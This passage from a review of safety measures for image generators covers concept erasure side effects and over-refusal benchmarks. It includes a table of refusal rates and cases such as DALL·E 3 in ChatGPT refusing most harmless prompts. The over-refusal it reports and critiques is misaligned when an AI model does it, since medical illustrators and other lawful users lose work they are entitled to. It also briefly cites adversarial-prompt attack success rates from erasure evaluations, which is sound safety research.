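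*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that erasing a concept mainly damages closely related ones, apart from a few odd exceptions such as the oboe. This helps explain why tests on everyday captions can miss the damage. For nudity, the closest lawful concepts are probably swimwear, breastfeeding, medical pictures and classical sculpture, so swimmers and medical illustrators may lose much more than the average user.

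Concept erasure sometimes removes the whole person from an image. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the erasure method ESD left no recognisable person in 4.0% to 7.6% of its pictures, according to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026). In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose checking for overly broad erasure by comparing how much a method reduces exposed genitals with how much it reduces other body parts. They compared 13 methods and found that more effective erasure often lowered general image quality.

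### Refusing harmless requests

On commercial services, users are more likely to notice refusals. None of the open models tested in *UniSAFE* (2026) refused anything, while commercial systems relied heavily on refusals. Over-refusal means rejecting a request that the rules should allow.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured over-refusal with 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and nearly as many harmful counterparts. In the last column below, a safe response is either a refusal or a picture that automated judges considered harmless.

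| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an output checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse and set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. The results are more useful for comparing systems. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

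Companies have since replaced these systems, but over-refusal remains. Dai and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of their neutral requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the missing pictures involved race, religion or profession, but those subjects make up about two-thirds of the benchmark, so this is only weak evidence that they triggered the refusals. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test for designers of interactive stories, reports that even GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

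Both models also accept many requests they should probably refuse. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for pictures that may not look harmful but would help someone cause harm. GPT Image 2 refused 5.4% of them and Nano Banana 2 refused 3.0%, yet Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the neutral requests in the other benchmark. The two benchmarks use very different prompts, but the results suggest that the filters respond too much to sensitive subjects and too little to how someone could use the picture.

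### Poor methods or poor calibration?

If the losses in quality, fairness and lawful use come from poor calibration, developers can reduce them by changing thresholds and rules. Stable Diffusion 2.1 supports this explanation, since loosening the filter probably helped restore decent pictures of people. The gap between the two versions of DALL·E 3, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to stricter rules in ChatGPT, also supports it. In a category about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones, a result that no reasonable balance between safety and usefulness would produce.

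Rewriting the safety policy can also improve detection without a better model. In *FVH-Bench*, replacing a general policy with one that broke the judgement into separate conditions raised GPT-5.4's score for detecting harmful pictures from 62.6 to 90.8.

But a new threshold often reduces one kind of error only by increasing another. The correlation in Cheng and colleagues' results suggests that companies have mostly been making this trade. A better method can reduce both. The developers' version of DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and handled harmful ones more safely. Yousaf and colleagues' results are even clearer. AdvUnlearn, DES and SAGE all kept the attack success rate at about 1% or less, but their TIFA scores ranged from 63.1 to 75.4. Safe-CLIP did worse than all three on both measures, so its loss of quality didn't bring stronger protection.

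Calibration therefore seems to explain much of the harm from data filters and refusals, while the choice of method explains more of the harm from erasure. Neither explains the loss of lawful uses that a developer excludes on purpose. OpenAI counted nudity in a medical context as a violation of DALL·E 3's rules and used examples of it to tighten the system. A more accurate filter would enforce that rule more consistently, making the system less useful to a medical illustrator. A website operator could exempt a hospital, but a restriction in an open model's weights applies to everyone until someone removes it through further training.
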